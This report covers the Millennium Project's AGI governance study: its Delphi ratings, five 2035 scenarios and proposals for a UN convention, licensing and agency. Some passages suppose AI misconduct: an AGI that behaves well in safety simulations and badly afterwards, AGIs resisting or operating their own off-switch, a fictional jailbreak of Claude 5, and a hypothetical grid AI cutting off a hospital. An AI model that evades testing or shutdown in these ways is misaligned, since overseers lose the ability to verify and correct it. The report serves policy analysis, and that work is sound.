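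Opposition to the computing centres is the clearest result in this part of the survey. Of the 180 people who rated the centres, 64 (36%) expected their effectiveness to be low or very low, compared with 20% for the TransInstitution. That 16-point gap is well outside the margin of about nine points that chance would explain under random sampling. People disagreed about the centres more than about anything else on the list, and only 41 chose the middle answer.

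### Why people liked or disliked them

Participants who opposed the computing centres mostly argued that they could not work. They said that anyone with a powerful gaming computer could already develop AI, that countries outside the treaty would build AGI anyway, and that companies would lose the profits that pay for research. One added that a few sites holding the world's best chips would be an irresistible target for hackers, so the UN would need the best cyber security on earth. The objection about gaming computers is the weakest, since running some AI system at home is very different from training the most powerful ones. The objection about countries outside the treaty is much harder to answer.

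The TransInstitution did well partly because it offered something to several kinds of people. It combined a new sort of international body with a set of narrow AI systems that would carry out the rules and report to the people in charge. Gordon had warned that answers to a question joining two ideas are hard to interpret, and the 90 favourable ratings do not show which half of the proposal people approved of. One participant liked using narrow AI for specific tasks but thought setting up the body might be harder than solving the technical problems, and compared supervising millions of AGI developments to one person being responsible for all the world's air traffic. Another saw no way for narrow AI to judge whether an AGI had broken an ethical principle, but still preferred this model to the two before it.

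It was also the model Glenn had considered potentially the most effective in the Millennium Project's earlier list. People his network recruited were more likely than most to have come across the idea already, though that does not discredit the result.

Supporters of the shared UN agency expected countries to trust it more than they would a body that included companies. Critics thought the existing organisations were too slow and bureaucratic and had too many agendas. The survey named the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme as partners, and one participant questioned whether trade agreements were relevant to governing intelligent beings.

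Decentralised AGI differs from the other proposals because it is more a way of building AGI than of governing it. Several comments addressed whether it would happen rather than whether it would be effective. Its defenders argued that open development would be visible to everyone, so people could respond quickly to harmful uses. The best reply came from a participant who expected a class system among AGIs, in which many would be free and trustworthy but individually powerless, while numerous others, backed by governments and companies, would have a great deal of power. Another participant objected that without an owner, nobody would be accountable.

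The panel seems to have liked the distinction between AGI and narrow AI, which is central to the Project's approach, more as a principle than as a way to organise an agency. Nearly half of the raters gave top marks to a clear distinction between governing the two. But commenters on the two-division agency, which was built on that distinction, worried that the definitions would keep changing, that the divisions would fight over new assignments, and that the difference would not matter once AGI existed. One participant defended the separation on the grounds that narrow AI is a tool and AGI would be more like a person, whom one consults.

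### What nobody could vote for

The survey was worded as if several important issues had already been decided. The first question, which asked for design concepts "for a UN AGI Agency to certify national licensing of nonmilitary AGI systems", assumed that there would be an agency, that countries would license AGI, and that the UN would certify the licences. Three of the other five questions about rules also assumed a UN agency, and no question asked whether there should be one.

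The 57% who gave top marks to compliance with a UN convention were rating a feature of an agency whose existence was a premise of the question. Someone can believe that countries should obey a treaty if there is one and still think that negotiating it would be a mistake, so the figure is weak evidence of support for the convention that Glenn later proposed.

Several participants were troubled by the restriction to non-military AGI. One asked how a civilian agency could control the spread of AGI by military agencies, and another found it contradictory to license only civilian systems while trying to prevent an arms race. A third expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research and concluded that no UN agency would be effective. Excluding military systems probably made the survey easier for governments to accept, but it left out the systems countries are most likely to compete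 over.

None of the options was a pause or a ban, though several contributors to the Millennium Project's Phase 1 report had wanted one. A participant who wanted to stop AGI development could write a comment or give every option a low rating, but a libertarian who thought all five institutions too intrusive would have given the same low ratings. Some of the 64 opponents of the computing centres may have wanted something stricter, and the totals do not separate them from people who wanted no controls.

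The Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023), a set of slides for a meeting held while the survey was open, included two possible models that the survey left out: a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an online network that would govern through information alone. Glenn's panel therefore never rated the atomic energy agency model, one of the best-known ideas in the debate, though in 2025 he mentioned something like it as a suggestion for the UN to study.

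The last question let people describe any system they liked, and its answers are in some ways more useful than the ratings. Two of the proposals came with a working model from another industry:

- **Aviation.** Each country licenses pilots and mechanics, approves aircraft parts after tests, makes spot checks and punishes offenders, while the UN coordinates the national rules.
- **Medicines.** The company that makes a product has to test its effects and report the results before it may sell it. Regulators go on monitoring it afterwards and can withdraw the licence, and the law divides responsibility for harm between producer and user.

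Aviation and drug regulation both depend on experience. Regulators know what to look for in an aircraft because they have studied many crashes, and a company can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers before selling it to millions. Another participant objected that no global system could work until AGI was mature and people understood how it failed. Until then, this participant would only track the technology and try to certify it. That advice is sound if early failures are small enough to learn from, but many of the Phase 1 contributors doubted that they would be.

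Other proposals included a certification mark that investors and governments would demand, majority voting with no vetoes, an audit system run by countries that do not develop AI, and limits on the resources needed to build AGI, similar to the limits on uranium enrichment. The last of these is the closest to a ban in the published answers.

### How ratings became recommendations

The report's opening summary recommends rules for developers, governments, the UN and users. The panel's scores did not determine which rules were included, since all five of the lowest-scoring ones appear: the user's log, the UN software, the real-time audit link, compassion, and learning from weapons treaties. No more than a third of raters had given any one of these a 9 or 10.

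The summary leaves out three of the nine highest-scoring rules, all about shutdown: the ban on disabling the human-controlled off-switch (75%, the panel's highest score), the ability of people and automatic systems to turn an AGI off (70%), and proof that automatic shutdown works (65%). It keeps the related rule that an AGI cannot operate its own power switch, and the software that pauses an AGI after an unexpected action. The staff probably thought that these made the other three unnecessary, but barring an AGI from operating its own switch does not guarantee that people can use it.

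The comments seem to have influenced the wording more than the scores did. The survey's rule required human supervision of both self-improvement and self-replication. A participant suggested separating the two, and the summary requires supervision only for self-replication, with "guidelines" for self-improvement. This weakens the rule considerably, because the machine is defined by its ability to rewrite itself. Other changes look like sensible responses to criticism. The ban on manipulation gained an exception for people who consent, for example to lose weight, and the instruction to put UN software in every AGI became advice to consider developing it.

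The summary also states that most of the panel thought AGI governance must be both global and national, with businesses, academics and NGOs taking part in every element, but none of the items the panel rated measured agreement with this. The closest were the rule on including experts and ethicists in management, with 60%, and the TransInstitution. The staff may have drawn a fair conclusion from the comments, but readers cannot check it because the published comments are a condensed selection without names or numbers.

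In the Project's defence, a low score on this measure does not mean that the panel opposed a rule. Learning from weapons treaties scored 28%, but most of the other panellists may have given it a 7 or 8, and a list of recommendations may reasonably include useful steps that few people consider vital. The summary calls its contents "potential" regulations that decision-makers should consider. Printing the scores beside them, as it does for the institutions, would have been better.

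The Project printed every score in the body of the report, along with comments from participants who dismissed much of the exercise. One participant called attempts to regulate AI "pure theatre", and another wrote that few people would take a UN agency seriously. In two comments, participants favoured private competition and asked who would regulate the regulators. Boris Grozdanoff, one of the few people to sign a comment, put the chance of a "singularity event" within six years at 90%, and thought that people could not control AI at all after that.

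## What do the five scenarios to 2035 describe?

The third phase of the study uses scenarios, stories that lead step by step from the present to a possible future, to explore what would happen if, for example, a government ignored a rule or a company built AGI in secret. The Delphi panel didn't have to address such questions because it rated rules one at a time. In July 2024 The Millennium Project (2024) announced first drafts of five scenarios, all ending in 2035, which would illustrate a range of futures "from failure to success". They came out in August 2026 in *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, a 169-page book that The Millennium Project sells.

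Two of the authors have described such futures elsewhere. David Wood posted a long scenario of failed AI governance on his blog about seven weeks before the announcement, and Glenn has sketched both the future he wants and the one he fears. The versions in the book may differ. This report can only outline the scenarios by Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova and José Cordeiro.

### The authors

Goertzel wants AGI to be decentralised, as he argued in Phase 1, and he wants it soon. Shapira calls this position "decentralized acceleration" in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

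Wood, who co-chairs the UK Node, wants close to the opposite. *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (Wood, 2025) argues for a global pause on any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI. Wood put the chance of such a pause at about two in three, while one commenter put it at one in a hundred. He helped write the 22 questions of Phase 1 and conducted some of the interviews, but his views have since changed.

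Todorova chairs the Bulgarian Node and has represented Bulgaria at UNESCO on AI. She sat on the AGI Panel that Glenn chaired, and in September 2025 the two went to New York to press for a special session of the UN General Assembly. Glenn wants national licences for AGI under a UN convention. Cordeiro chairs the Venezuelan Node and is best known for arguing that medicine can defeat ageing, the subject of his book *Death of Death*.

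The five writers do differ, especially Goertzel and Wood, but four of them hold posts in the Millennium Project, and Goertzel was a major contributor to Phase 1. None of the five works for a leading AI company or comes from China, though decisions made by those companies and in China will probably matter most.

### How governance fails in Wood's scenario

Wood (2024), in *Dateline*, starts from the assumption that people will get plenty of warnings about AI and find an excuse to ignore each one. His first warnings are real, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max. The later ones are invented:

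- **2025.** The UN holds a grand assembly called "AI: the people decide". Delegates declare their support for justice and jobs, and hardly discuss the risks of more advanced systems. "Accelerationists", who want superintelligence as fast as possible, have quietly encouraged the distraction.
- **2028.** An anti-technology group gets round the safeguards on a model called Claude 5 and uses it to design a virus, Covid-28, that should kill only people who wear smartwatches. Nearly a billion people die. Governments dust down a second EU AI Act, left unimplemented since 2026, and then fail to implement it again.
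- **2029.** A cult that takes orders from an AI avatar almost starts a nuclear war. Another country's AI hacks in and stops it. Safety campaigners expect the world to wake up, but the accelerationists decide that they must go faster.
- **Early 2030s.** The climate tips into a new state, and some countries use AI to alter the weather at other countries' expense. Somebody releases a new version of the virus, aimed at political leaders. Malware follows in retaliation, and nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI systems launch unexpectedly.

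By 1 January 2036 no humans are left. The narrator is an isolated AI that survived. At the end, visiting aliens help it send the story back to 2024.

A coalition of safety campaigners and sympathetic officials gets signatures on three pledges: AI should never have sole control of dangerous weapons, an independent licensing body should audit advanced systems before release, and work should continue on remote off-switches. Many politicians sign without much interest and overlook violations. The best-funded developers work in secret and never join, and one of them reaches superintelligence first.

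Wood's scenario is as much about ordinary AI used in the wrong places as about AGI. Oddly, the winner does little in it. Malware and badly built software cause the missile launches, and most of the causes Wood lists are human, such as tribal loyalty, overconfidence and embarrassment at having been wrong.

It also contains a criticism that is awkward for the Millennium Project. Wood's list of the mistakes that doomed humanity includes an "unnecessary definitional gulf" between narrow and general AI, with different groups responsible for the safety of each. The case for a separate AGI convention depends on that distinction. But in his review of Glenn's book a year later, Wood praised Glenn for refusing to let AGI become a side issue in debates about today's AI, as it does at the imaginary UN assembly. The two views are consistent if AGI gets its own place on the agenda but not a separate regulator.

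### Glenn's two futures

In Imagining the Digital Future's *Essays Part II*, a collection of expert opinions, Glenn wrote that if national licensing and global governance are working before AGI reaches the internet, a "self-actualization economy" will begin. If they come too late, he warned, an ASI could emerge beyond human control, understanding and even awareness.

The idea of a self-actualization economy comes from *Work/Technology 2050*, the Project's earlier study of automation and jobs. That study had three scenarios: one mixed, one of political and economic turmoil, and one hopeful. In the hopeful scenario, governments see AGI coming and prepare a basic income, and people increasingly choose work they find meaningful instead of working because they need the wages. The turmoil arises because governments made no such plans.

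This good future would have barely started by 2035. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Theme 5*, Glenn said the transition to it would "ideally" have begun by 2040.

### Three scenarios in outline

The scenarios by Goertzel, Todorova and Cordeiro also run to 2035 and deal with how the world governs AGI. Their starting assumptions, decisive events and end states can't safely be guessed from what the three advocate. Wood, for example, had written a story in which nobody pauses, yet by 2025 he thought a pause more likely than not. Goertzel's scenario may likewise not be about decentralised AGI, one of the five institutions in the Delphi, even though he would be an obvious person to write about it.

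### From fifteen stories to five

The original plan was more systematic. In *SFF Org funding long form*, Glenn (2021) asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term survival, for $1,076,250 over two years. For each model of governance, the Project would write one scenario of mixed success, one of lost control and one of plausible success. Five models would produce 15 scenarios of two or three pages each. A steering committee would criticise them, a second Real-Time Delphi would address any unresolved issues, and the staff would rewrite the scenarios after each step.

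That design would have let readers compare the scenarios directly. If a UN agency did well in one and badly in another, they could look for the condition that made the difference. With five scenarios by five authors, the institution, the circumstances and the author's temperament can all change at once, so a happy ending might be due to a good institution or to an optimistic author.

The scenarios went through peer review, which was under way in 2025, according to an earlier version of The Millennium Project's page on the study. The Project's public accounts of Phase 3 do not mention the second Delphi. Lack of money may be the reason, since Glenn's application listed a budget of $50,000 for the previous year, with all staff working as volunteers.

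*Presentation of the Report Phase 1 by the Millennium Project* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023) explained to Finnish colleagues that the first two phases were supposed to supply the scenarios' content. The Millennium Project sums up the sequence as three questions: what the issues are, what to do about them, and how this might turn out. In Wood's scenario, the licensing body and remote off-switch resemble rules from the Delphi, and his closing advice to use narrow AI in overseeing superintelligence is similar to the TransInstitution, the most popular institution in the Delphi.

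### What a scenario can test

Glenn defines scenarios as stories that connect the present to possible future conditions through "plausible cause and effect links". They carry no probabilities. The think tank CFG likewise says its AI scenarios are a way to find critical decision points, not predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, aimed for predictive accuracy.

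A detailed story is more convincing than a vague one, but it is also less likely to come true, because every added event is another thing that might not happen. Wood's ending needs at least six turns: the UN assembly fails, Covid-28 spreads, the near-war teaches the wrong lesson, the climate tips, somebody releases the second virus, and malware sets off the missiles. Suppose each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened. The chance of the whole chain would be

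$$0.8^6\approx0.26$$

and at 50% each it would be under 2%. This matters little if the purpose is to find weaknesses. A safety rule that fails in an unlikely story may fail in the same way in many others. Wood himself calls his scenario "self-unfulfilling", meaning that he wrote it to help prevent it.

The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (2024) proposed that the United States authorise a licensing system for AGI and have NIST, its standards agency, prepare simulations to test an AGI's safety before it gets a licence.

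In Glenn's good future, the system is ready in time. A developer submits its AGI, the simulations reveal dangerous behaviour, and the developer must fix it before release. Other countries require the same under a global agreement. This works only if the regulator can recognise an AGI, every capable developer applies, and no country approves its own companies' AGIs without proper scrutiny.

All of these conditions fail in Wood's story. Commentators insist that whatever is causing trouble doesn't count as AI. The most dangerous developers never apply. His best example of favouritism comes from real life. He says that the US aviation regulator approved the 737 Max despite safety concerns because it did not want an American company to lose out to foreign competitors. Several Delphi participants had proposed aviation as a model for governing AGI. Regulators could ground the aircraft after the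 second crash, but an AGI that had copied itself across the internet might be impossible to recall.

The Delphi's rules left out military systems, so a licence based on them would also not have applied to the faulty AI connected to nuclear weapons.

Licensing therefore looks useful but heavily dependent on some of the Delphi's less popular rules, such as inspections and chip controls. Without rules like these, a secret developer could ignore the licensing requirement. Wood later suggested concentrating controls on large clusters of chips and on the few companies that supply unique chipmaking services.

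Glenn assumes that licensing works, and Wood assumes that people evade it. Neither scenario addresses the most technical part of the proposal, which is whether a simulation can reveal that an AGI is dangerous. An AGI that behaved well in every simulation and badly afterwards would defeat the rule even if everyone obeyed it. A third scenario could usefully start from that case.

### The early events and the record to December 2026

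Most of the dated events in Wood's scenario are still in the future, but a few can be compared with what happened. The UN did not hold the assembly called "AI: the people decide" that the scenario places in spring 2025. The General Assembly did create the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025, a modest step that does not appear in the scenario.

Wood's description of an unimplemented European law is closer to what happened. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the amendment took effect and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, so Wood was right about the delay, though too pessimistic about the rest.

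A Claude 5 also exists, at least in name, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The name was easy to guess, and the main events in Wood's scenario, the jailbreak and the virus, do not happen until 2028.

He also expected convincing fakes to bring worse politicians to power. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) puts spending by campaigns and their allies on AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections at over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The increase does not show that the ads changed who won.

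The AI companies' behaviour may be the clearest departure from the story. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Wood's accelerationists also warn about AI in public, but they don't mean it. The companies' statements therefore fit his plot whether or not they are sincere, and only what the companies do next will show whether they meant them.

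Relations between the United States and China may also be better than in the story. In an interview in The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026), Glenn spoke of quiet moves towards an agreement between the two countries to contain their race. This was his own reading of events, and neither government had announced such an agreement at the time.

Glenn wanted licensing to work before anyone released AGI. If Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang were right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, it reached the public before such a system existed. A licensing body would have had to decide whether they were right. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out their goals, with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.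 A regulator with a threshold of, say, 80% would have licensed or ignored the same model depending on which software it used for the test.

### From scenarios to national workshops

*Work/Technology 2050* contains three scenarios. The Project gave them to national workshops, where people who had not written them suggested what their own countries should do about the problems in the stories. The staff reduced the suggestions to 90 actions and asked a global panel to assess them. The 90 actions cover government, business and labour, education, the arts and media, and science and technology.

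The Project plans to repeat this process in its current study of how AGI might hold societies together or drive them apart. According to The Millennium Project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, the Project chose the subject because it had found little detailed research on how AGI could affect "social coherence" except through unemployment. A focus on unemployment leaves out, for example, how spending much of the day talking to machines affects people's friendships or public debate.

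Di Berardo says the results of the Real-Time Delphi will go into a new set of scenarios, which Node chairs will use in national workshops. The survey is still open, so its final results will not be ready before 2027.

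## How would the proposed UN convention and agency work?

In May 2025, Glenn's AGI Panel asked the UN General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider a global observatory, a certification system, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The Millennium Project's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), the Portuguese edition of the panel's report, introduces each in one paragraph, without enough detail to implement it. Most details of how they would work come from Glenn's other writing, the 2023 Delphi, and people who have made similar proposals.

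### The four recommendations

The observatory would track research relevant to AGI and warn UN member states early about security risks. The panel did not name anyone to run it, but wanted it to draw on the UN Scientific Panel, a group of 40 AI experts, and on UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI.

The UN Scientific Panel could not easily do the job itself. Its 2026 report avoided policy recommendations, according to The Stack. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides from May, Glenn (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as regretting that it has no working group on AGI. One group studies misalignment, but Bengio said that most members worried more about current harms and that some resisted discussing loss of control.

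An observatory would also need information that companies rarely publish, such as the size of their training runs and the results of failed safety tests. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), which is unconnected with Glenn's proposal despite the publication's name, describes a cheap way to collect it. National governments would gather and analyse the data, and the UN would compile their reports and send follow-up questions. This plan is weak because the United States and China would supply most of the data that matters, and neither is likely to report its own secret projects.

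The certification system would identify good safety practices and certify an AGI's security, development and use. According to Glenn, certifiers would have to verify that the AGI is aligned with human values, does not deceive people and stays under control. They would need reliable tests for all of this, and auditors that rival governments trust. The panel did not specify who would issue the certificates.

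The framework convention would cover both AGI's risks and the distribution of its benefits. It would sort AGI into risk tiers. The lowest tier might require only common technical standards, a higher one might require a licence, and the highest might require countries to do the work in joint research facilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) considers tiers useful because their clear structure helps developers, regulators and the public discuss how much risk is acceptable. The convention would also include red lines or tripwires. Red lines are outright bans, for example on systems that copy themselves without permission. Tripwires are abilities that trigger extra precautions. For example, a developer would have to tighten its security once a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

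The panel cited an existing plan of this kind, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a quick agreement on principles, with separate protocols on the most urgent problems, including one on public safety and security. If the AGI convention followed the usual pattern, its member states would run it through regular conferences prepared by a small secretariat.

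The last recommendation was only for a study of whether to create an agency. In his 2026 slides, Glenn suggested a General Assembly resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" to carry out the study. A committee of volunteer countries could start sooner than one that needed all 193 UN members to agree, but countries that stayed out could more easily ignore its conclusions. The committee would have to settle the agency's powers, budget, and relationship with existing UN bodies.

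Some people think a new agency is premature. *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024) did not recommend one, but accepted that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious. Glenn replies that nothing is restraining the race to AGI while governments look for gaps in the existing system. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023) had already judged existing institutions insufficient for large general-purpose models. By July 2026, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) was calling the need for an international agency urgent. A feasibility study is a reasonable compromise, because it commits nobody to an agency and would shorten the delay if governments later wanted one.

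### One AGI, from the laboratory to shutdown

The Project's fuller design is in the recommendations it drew from the 2023 Delphi. Suppose a South Korean company builds an AGI called Nuri to run electricity grids. Under these recommendations, Nuri would go through six stages:

1. **Safety proof.** The company has to prove that Nuri is safe and aligned with recognised values. Auditors examine its training material, and the company shows that Nuri shuts down automatically if it breaks a rule. A national standards body tests it in simulated blackouts and cyberattacks.
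2. **National licence.** South Korea's regulator reviews an independent audit and issues a licence. The licence lists what Nuri may do alone, such as moving power between lines, and what needs a person's approval, such as cutting off a district. National law settles who pays for any damage.
3. **UN certification.** The UN agency checks that South Korea's licensing procedure meets the international standard. Other countries then have a reason to trust the licence.
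4. **Continuous audit.** Software inside Nuri reports to the regulator while Nuri runs, and the regulator's system is connected to the UN agency's. The grid's operators keep a log from which investigators could reconstruct any decision.
5. **Inspection.** Authorised outsiders arrive without notice to check that the company still meets the terms of its licence. The UN agency can examine Nuri's code at random, under rules that protect trade secrets.
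6. **Shutdown.** One night Nuri cuts off a hospital to save a transformer. The audit software pauses it and starts an investigation. People could also have switched it off themselves. If the company repeatedly broke the rules, the authorities could intercept its chips and electricity.

The last stage works only if people can run the grid without Nuri, because otherwise nobody would dare to use the off-switch. A sensible licence would therefore require the operators to keep a manual system and practise using it.

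Nuri can also rewrite its own code, so the version running in March may not be the one the auditors tested in January. This is the main reason for auditing it continuously. According to The Millennium Project, one Delphi participant wanted a stricter approach. Developers would keep an AGI where it could not change its own code and could only suggest improvements for them to consider for the next release. Regulators could then test each release before anyone used it. This would give up much of the benefit of self-improvement, but it would ensure that the licence covered the system in use.

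The UN agency's role is also ambiguous. One recommendation refers to "UN certification of a national license", and another has the UN certify licensing procedures. If the agency had to approve every licence, it could veto any AGI and would need a large technical staff. If it only checked procedures, a small team might be enough, but a careless national regulator could approve a dangerous system between checks.

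### The TransInstitution

Glenn would prefer to run such an agency as a TransInstitution, his model for a mixed body in which no group has a majority. If governments, companies, NGOs, universities and international organisations each had 20 of 100 votes, for example, governments would need at least 31 votes from the others to pass a rule. The idea is that companies know the technology, NGOs and universities can challenge them, and governments can enforce the resulting rules.

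In the version the Delphi panel preferred by a small margin, narrow AI systems would do the routine work. One might check users' logs and another might watch for unlabelled AI output, and each would report to people at the TransInstitution and the national agencies. This would help because no staff could read everything that millions of AGIs did. But a narrow system can apply only the tests it is given, so people would still have to judge unfamiliar cases.

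The nearest precedent for a TransInstitution is the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919. Each member country sends four delegates, of whom two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. Each delegate votes separately, so governments have only half the votes, and they have accepted this arrangement for a century. However, its conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. A TransInstitution would have the same limit, because companies and universities cannot make law for a country.

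If everybody had equal votes, companies would also vote on rules for their own products. One Delphi participant proposed a governing board of governments and non-government representatives, a separate advisory council for industry, and an independent board of AI evaluators around the world. Companies could then contribute their knowledge without voting on their own licences. That seems better than equal votes for everybody, at least for decisions about particular systems.

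### Which AGI would the treaty cover?

Everything in this design depends on what counts as AGI, and the Project's answer has changed. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn divides AGI into three stages:

- **Early AGI** equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. Glenn notes that, by this definition, some people think AGI already exists.
- **Mid AGI** can rewrite its own code and keep improving itself. Glenn thought this could arrive in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, and that without regulation people might be unable to turn it off.
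- **Later AGI** is in transition to superintelligence beyond human control. Some people expect superintelligence to emerge from interactions among millions of AGI agents.

The AGI Panel's report contains two of these definitions. Its summary describes early AGI, but the panel's mandate, which Wood (2025) quotes in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, describes mid AGI because it keeps the study's original requirement that an AGI can edit its own code. A treaty could not use both definitions for the same duty.

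The choice also affects Glenn's deadline for licensing and a UN agency, which is the release of AGI on the internet. He repeated this deadline in *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance* (2026). Governments may have already missed it if early AGI counts, but by his estimate they have until at least 2028 if only mid AGI counts.

None of the three stages would make a good legal trigger as currently defined. For early AGI, negotiators would have to decide how many tasks count as "diverse" and which tests to use. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its supporting software, so a treaty would also have to specify that software.

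The trigger for mid AGI, a system rewriting its own code, sounds more precise but has a loophole. A modern AI system's behaviour depends much more on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, than on the code that runs them. A system could become far more capable by changing its weights, without editing its code. It could also design a successor that its developers then train. A company might argue that neither counts as a system rewriting its code. The definition should therefore cover any change that makes the system or its successor more capable.

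Later AGI wouldn't work as the trigger for a duty, because people would already have lost control and no one could enforce it. The agency also couldn't detect later AGI by examining one AGI at a time if it emerges from the interactions of millions, each of which may have a valid licence. The agency would need some way to monitor how AGIs behave together.

The slides also list four conditions for shutting a system down, which Glenn attributes to the chief executive of Microsoft AI. A system should be stopped when, without human involvement, it can improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources, and act autonomously. Requiring all four seems too lenient, because a system that set its own goals, acquired money and computers, and acted alone could do great damage even if it never improved itself.

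A better treaty would attach stricter duties to each ability as it appears. The table illustrates how this could work and is not the panel's proposal.

| What the system can do | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Match people on a wide range of agreed tests | Registration, strong security, labelled output and reports of accidents |
| Improve itself or design a better successor | A licence before further training, and human approval of each change |
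| Set its own goals or acquire resources without approval | Work only in a joint research facility |
| Do all of these without human involvement | Shutdown |

These categories would still produce disputes. The treaty would have to specify which body settles them and what happens in the meantime. Applying the stricter category until that body decides would remove a company's incentive to drag out a dispute.

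Some researchers would avoid much of this by regulating computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)*, a review of proposals made since 2023, recommended a treaty requiring rigorous oversight of any AI that took more than a set amount of computing to develop. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Regulators can estimate computing power before training starts, but can test abilities only afterwards. However, the threshold would go out of date as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing. The threshold would work best for choosing which systems regulators must examine, and regulators could then use ability tests to decide what to do next.

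The Millennium Project's *AGI Background* proposed a single UN convention on AI, with one section on narrow AI and another on AGI. A system that fell just short of the AGI definition would then still be covered by the section on narrow AI. The AGI Panel asked for a convention on AGI alone, but Glenn's 2026 slides refer to a draft treaty on "AI and AGI". José Villalobos, a member of the panel, is leading work on that draft at the Future of Life Institute. The combined treaty is the better idea because the line between narrow AI and AGI is hard to draw.

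### Nuclear power, aviation and climate

Glenn's licensing system is closer to the aviation model that one Delphi participant proposed than to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although people often describe the proposed agency as an IAEA for AI. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common standards and audits the national authorities.

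| | IAEA | ICAO | Proposed AGI agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Nuclear material and the sites that handle it | Countries' oversight of aviation safety | Countries' licensing procedures, and possibly AGI code |
| Who licenses | National regulators | National regulators | National regulators |
| Military systems | Five nuclear powers may keep theirs outside inspection | Exempt | Exempt in the 2023 Delphi |
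| After a serious breach | Its board reports the country to the UN Security Council | Other countries may refuse the country's aircraft or licences | Authorities could intercept chips and electricity |

Countries follow ICAO's aviation rules largely because those that ignore them can lose access to foreign airports, so ICAO does not need a police force. An AGI treaty could use the same pressure if its members refused to buy or connect to AGIs from countries without certification. That would matter to a company that wanted to sell its system abroad, but not to a government or company that built one for its own use. The refusal would also be harder to enforce than an airport ban, because software can cross a border unnoticed.

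The IAEA is a better model for finding secret projects. Its inspectors measure and seal nuclear material and compare what they find with a country's records. Uranium suits this method because it is a physical substance and bombs need a known quantity of it. Glenn points out that uranium also cannot rewrite itself or outsmart the people managing it, and that scientists understand nuclear reactions. He concludes that AGI would be much harder to manage and that the feasibility study should not simply copy the IAEA.

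The climate convention of 1992 is the obvious model for a framework convention. It committed governments to preventing dangerous climate change, reporting their emissions and meeting regularly, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target. Countries join a framework convention quickly because they agree to little at first.

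A framework convention may be the wrong model for AGI. Glenn himself cites global warming as a danger that people have understood for decades without creating an international system to reverse it. A convention on AGI could fail in the same way, with annual conferences and no binding protocol. The ozone treaties are more encouraging. Countries agreed on a framework in 1985 and, only two years later, on the Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone. *Proposal for the Establishment of an International Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (Christoph, 2024) drew on that protocol to design a UN organisation for AGI. A small number of companies made the chemicals, just as a small number are developing AGI, but the chemical companies could develop substitutes and go on making money, and there is no obvious substitute for AGI.

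Negotiators could avoid the climate convention's main weakness by finishing the first protocol at the same time as the convention. That protocol could cover a few red lines and a duty to report large training runs, and leave the harder tiers for later.

### The legal steps, and how long they take

The campaign's first aim is a special session of the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General must call one if the Security Council or a majority of members, currently 97 of 193, asks for it. The Assembly can also schedule one by resolution. In December 2018 it decided to hold a session on corruption, which met in June 2021, while the session on COVID-19 met in December 2020, less than a year after the outbreak became widely known. Such sessions usually end in a political declaration, which has no legal force.

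To create a convention, the Assembly would normally pass a resolution setting up a negotiating committee. Once the committee had agreed on a text, governments would sign it and then ratify it under their own laws. In the United States, ratification requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The convention would come into force after a set number of countries had ratified it, and would bind only the countries that ratified it.

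A specialised agency, such as ICAO or the World Health Organization, has its own founding treaty. It joins the UN system through an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which the General Assembly must approve. The IAEA also has its own treaty, but it is formally a related organisation and reports directly to the Assembly and, where necessary, the Security Council.

The Assembly could create a weaker body much faster by resolution. The UN's industrial development organisation began that way in 1966 and became a specialised agency only in 1985. In its submission to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, CFG wanted to keep the option of working through Assembly resolutions, so that a few states could not block everyone else. Such a body could run the observatory or develop common audit methods, but it could not require a country to admit inspectors.

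Earlier cases give some idea of the time needed.

| Case | Work began | Text agreed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO's founding convention | November 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | 2 years 5 months |
| Climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years 3 months |
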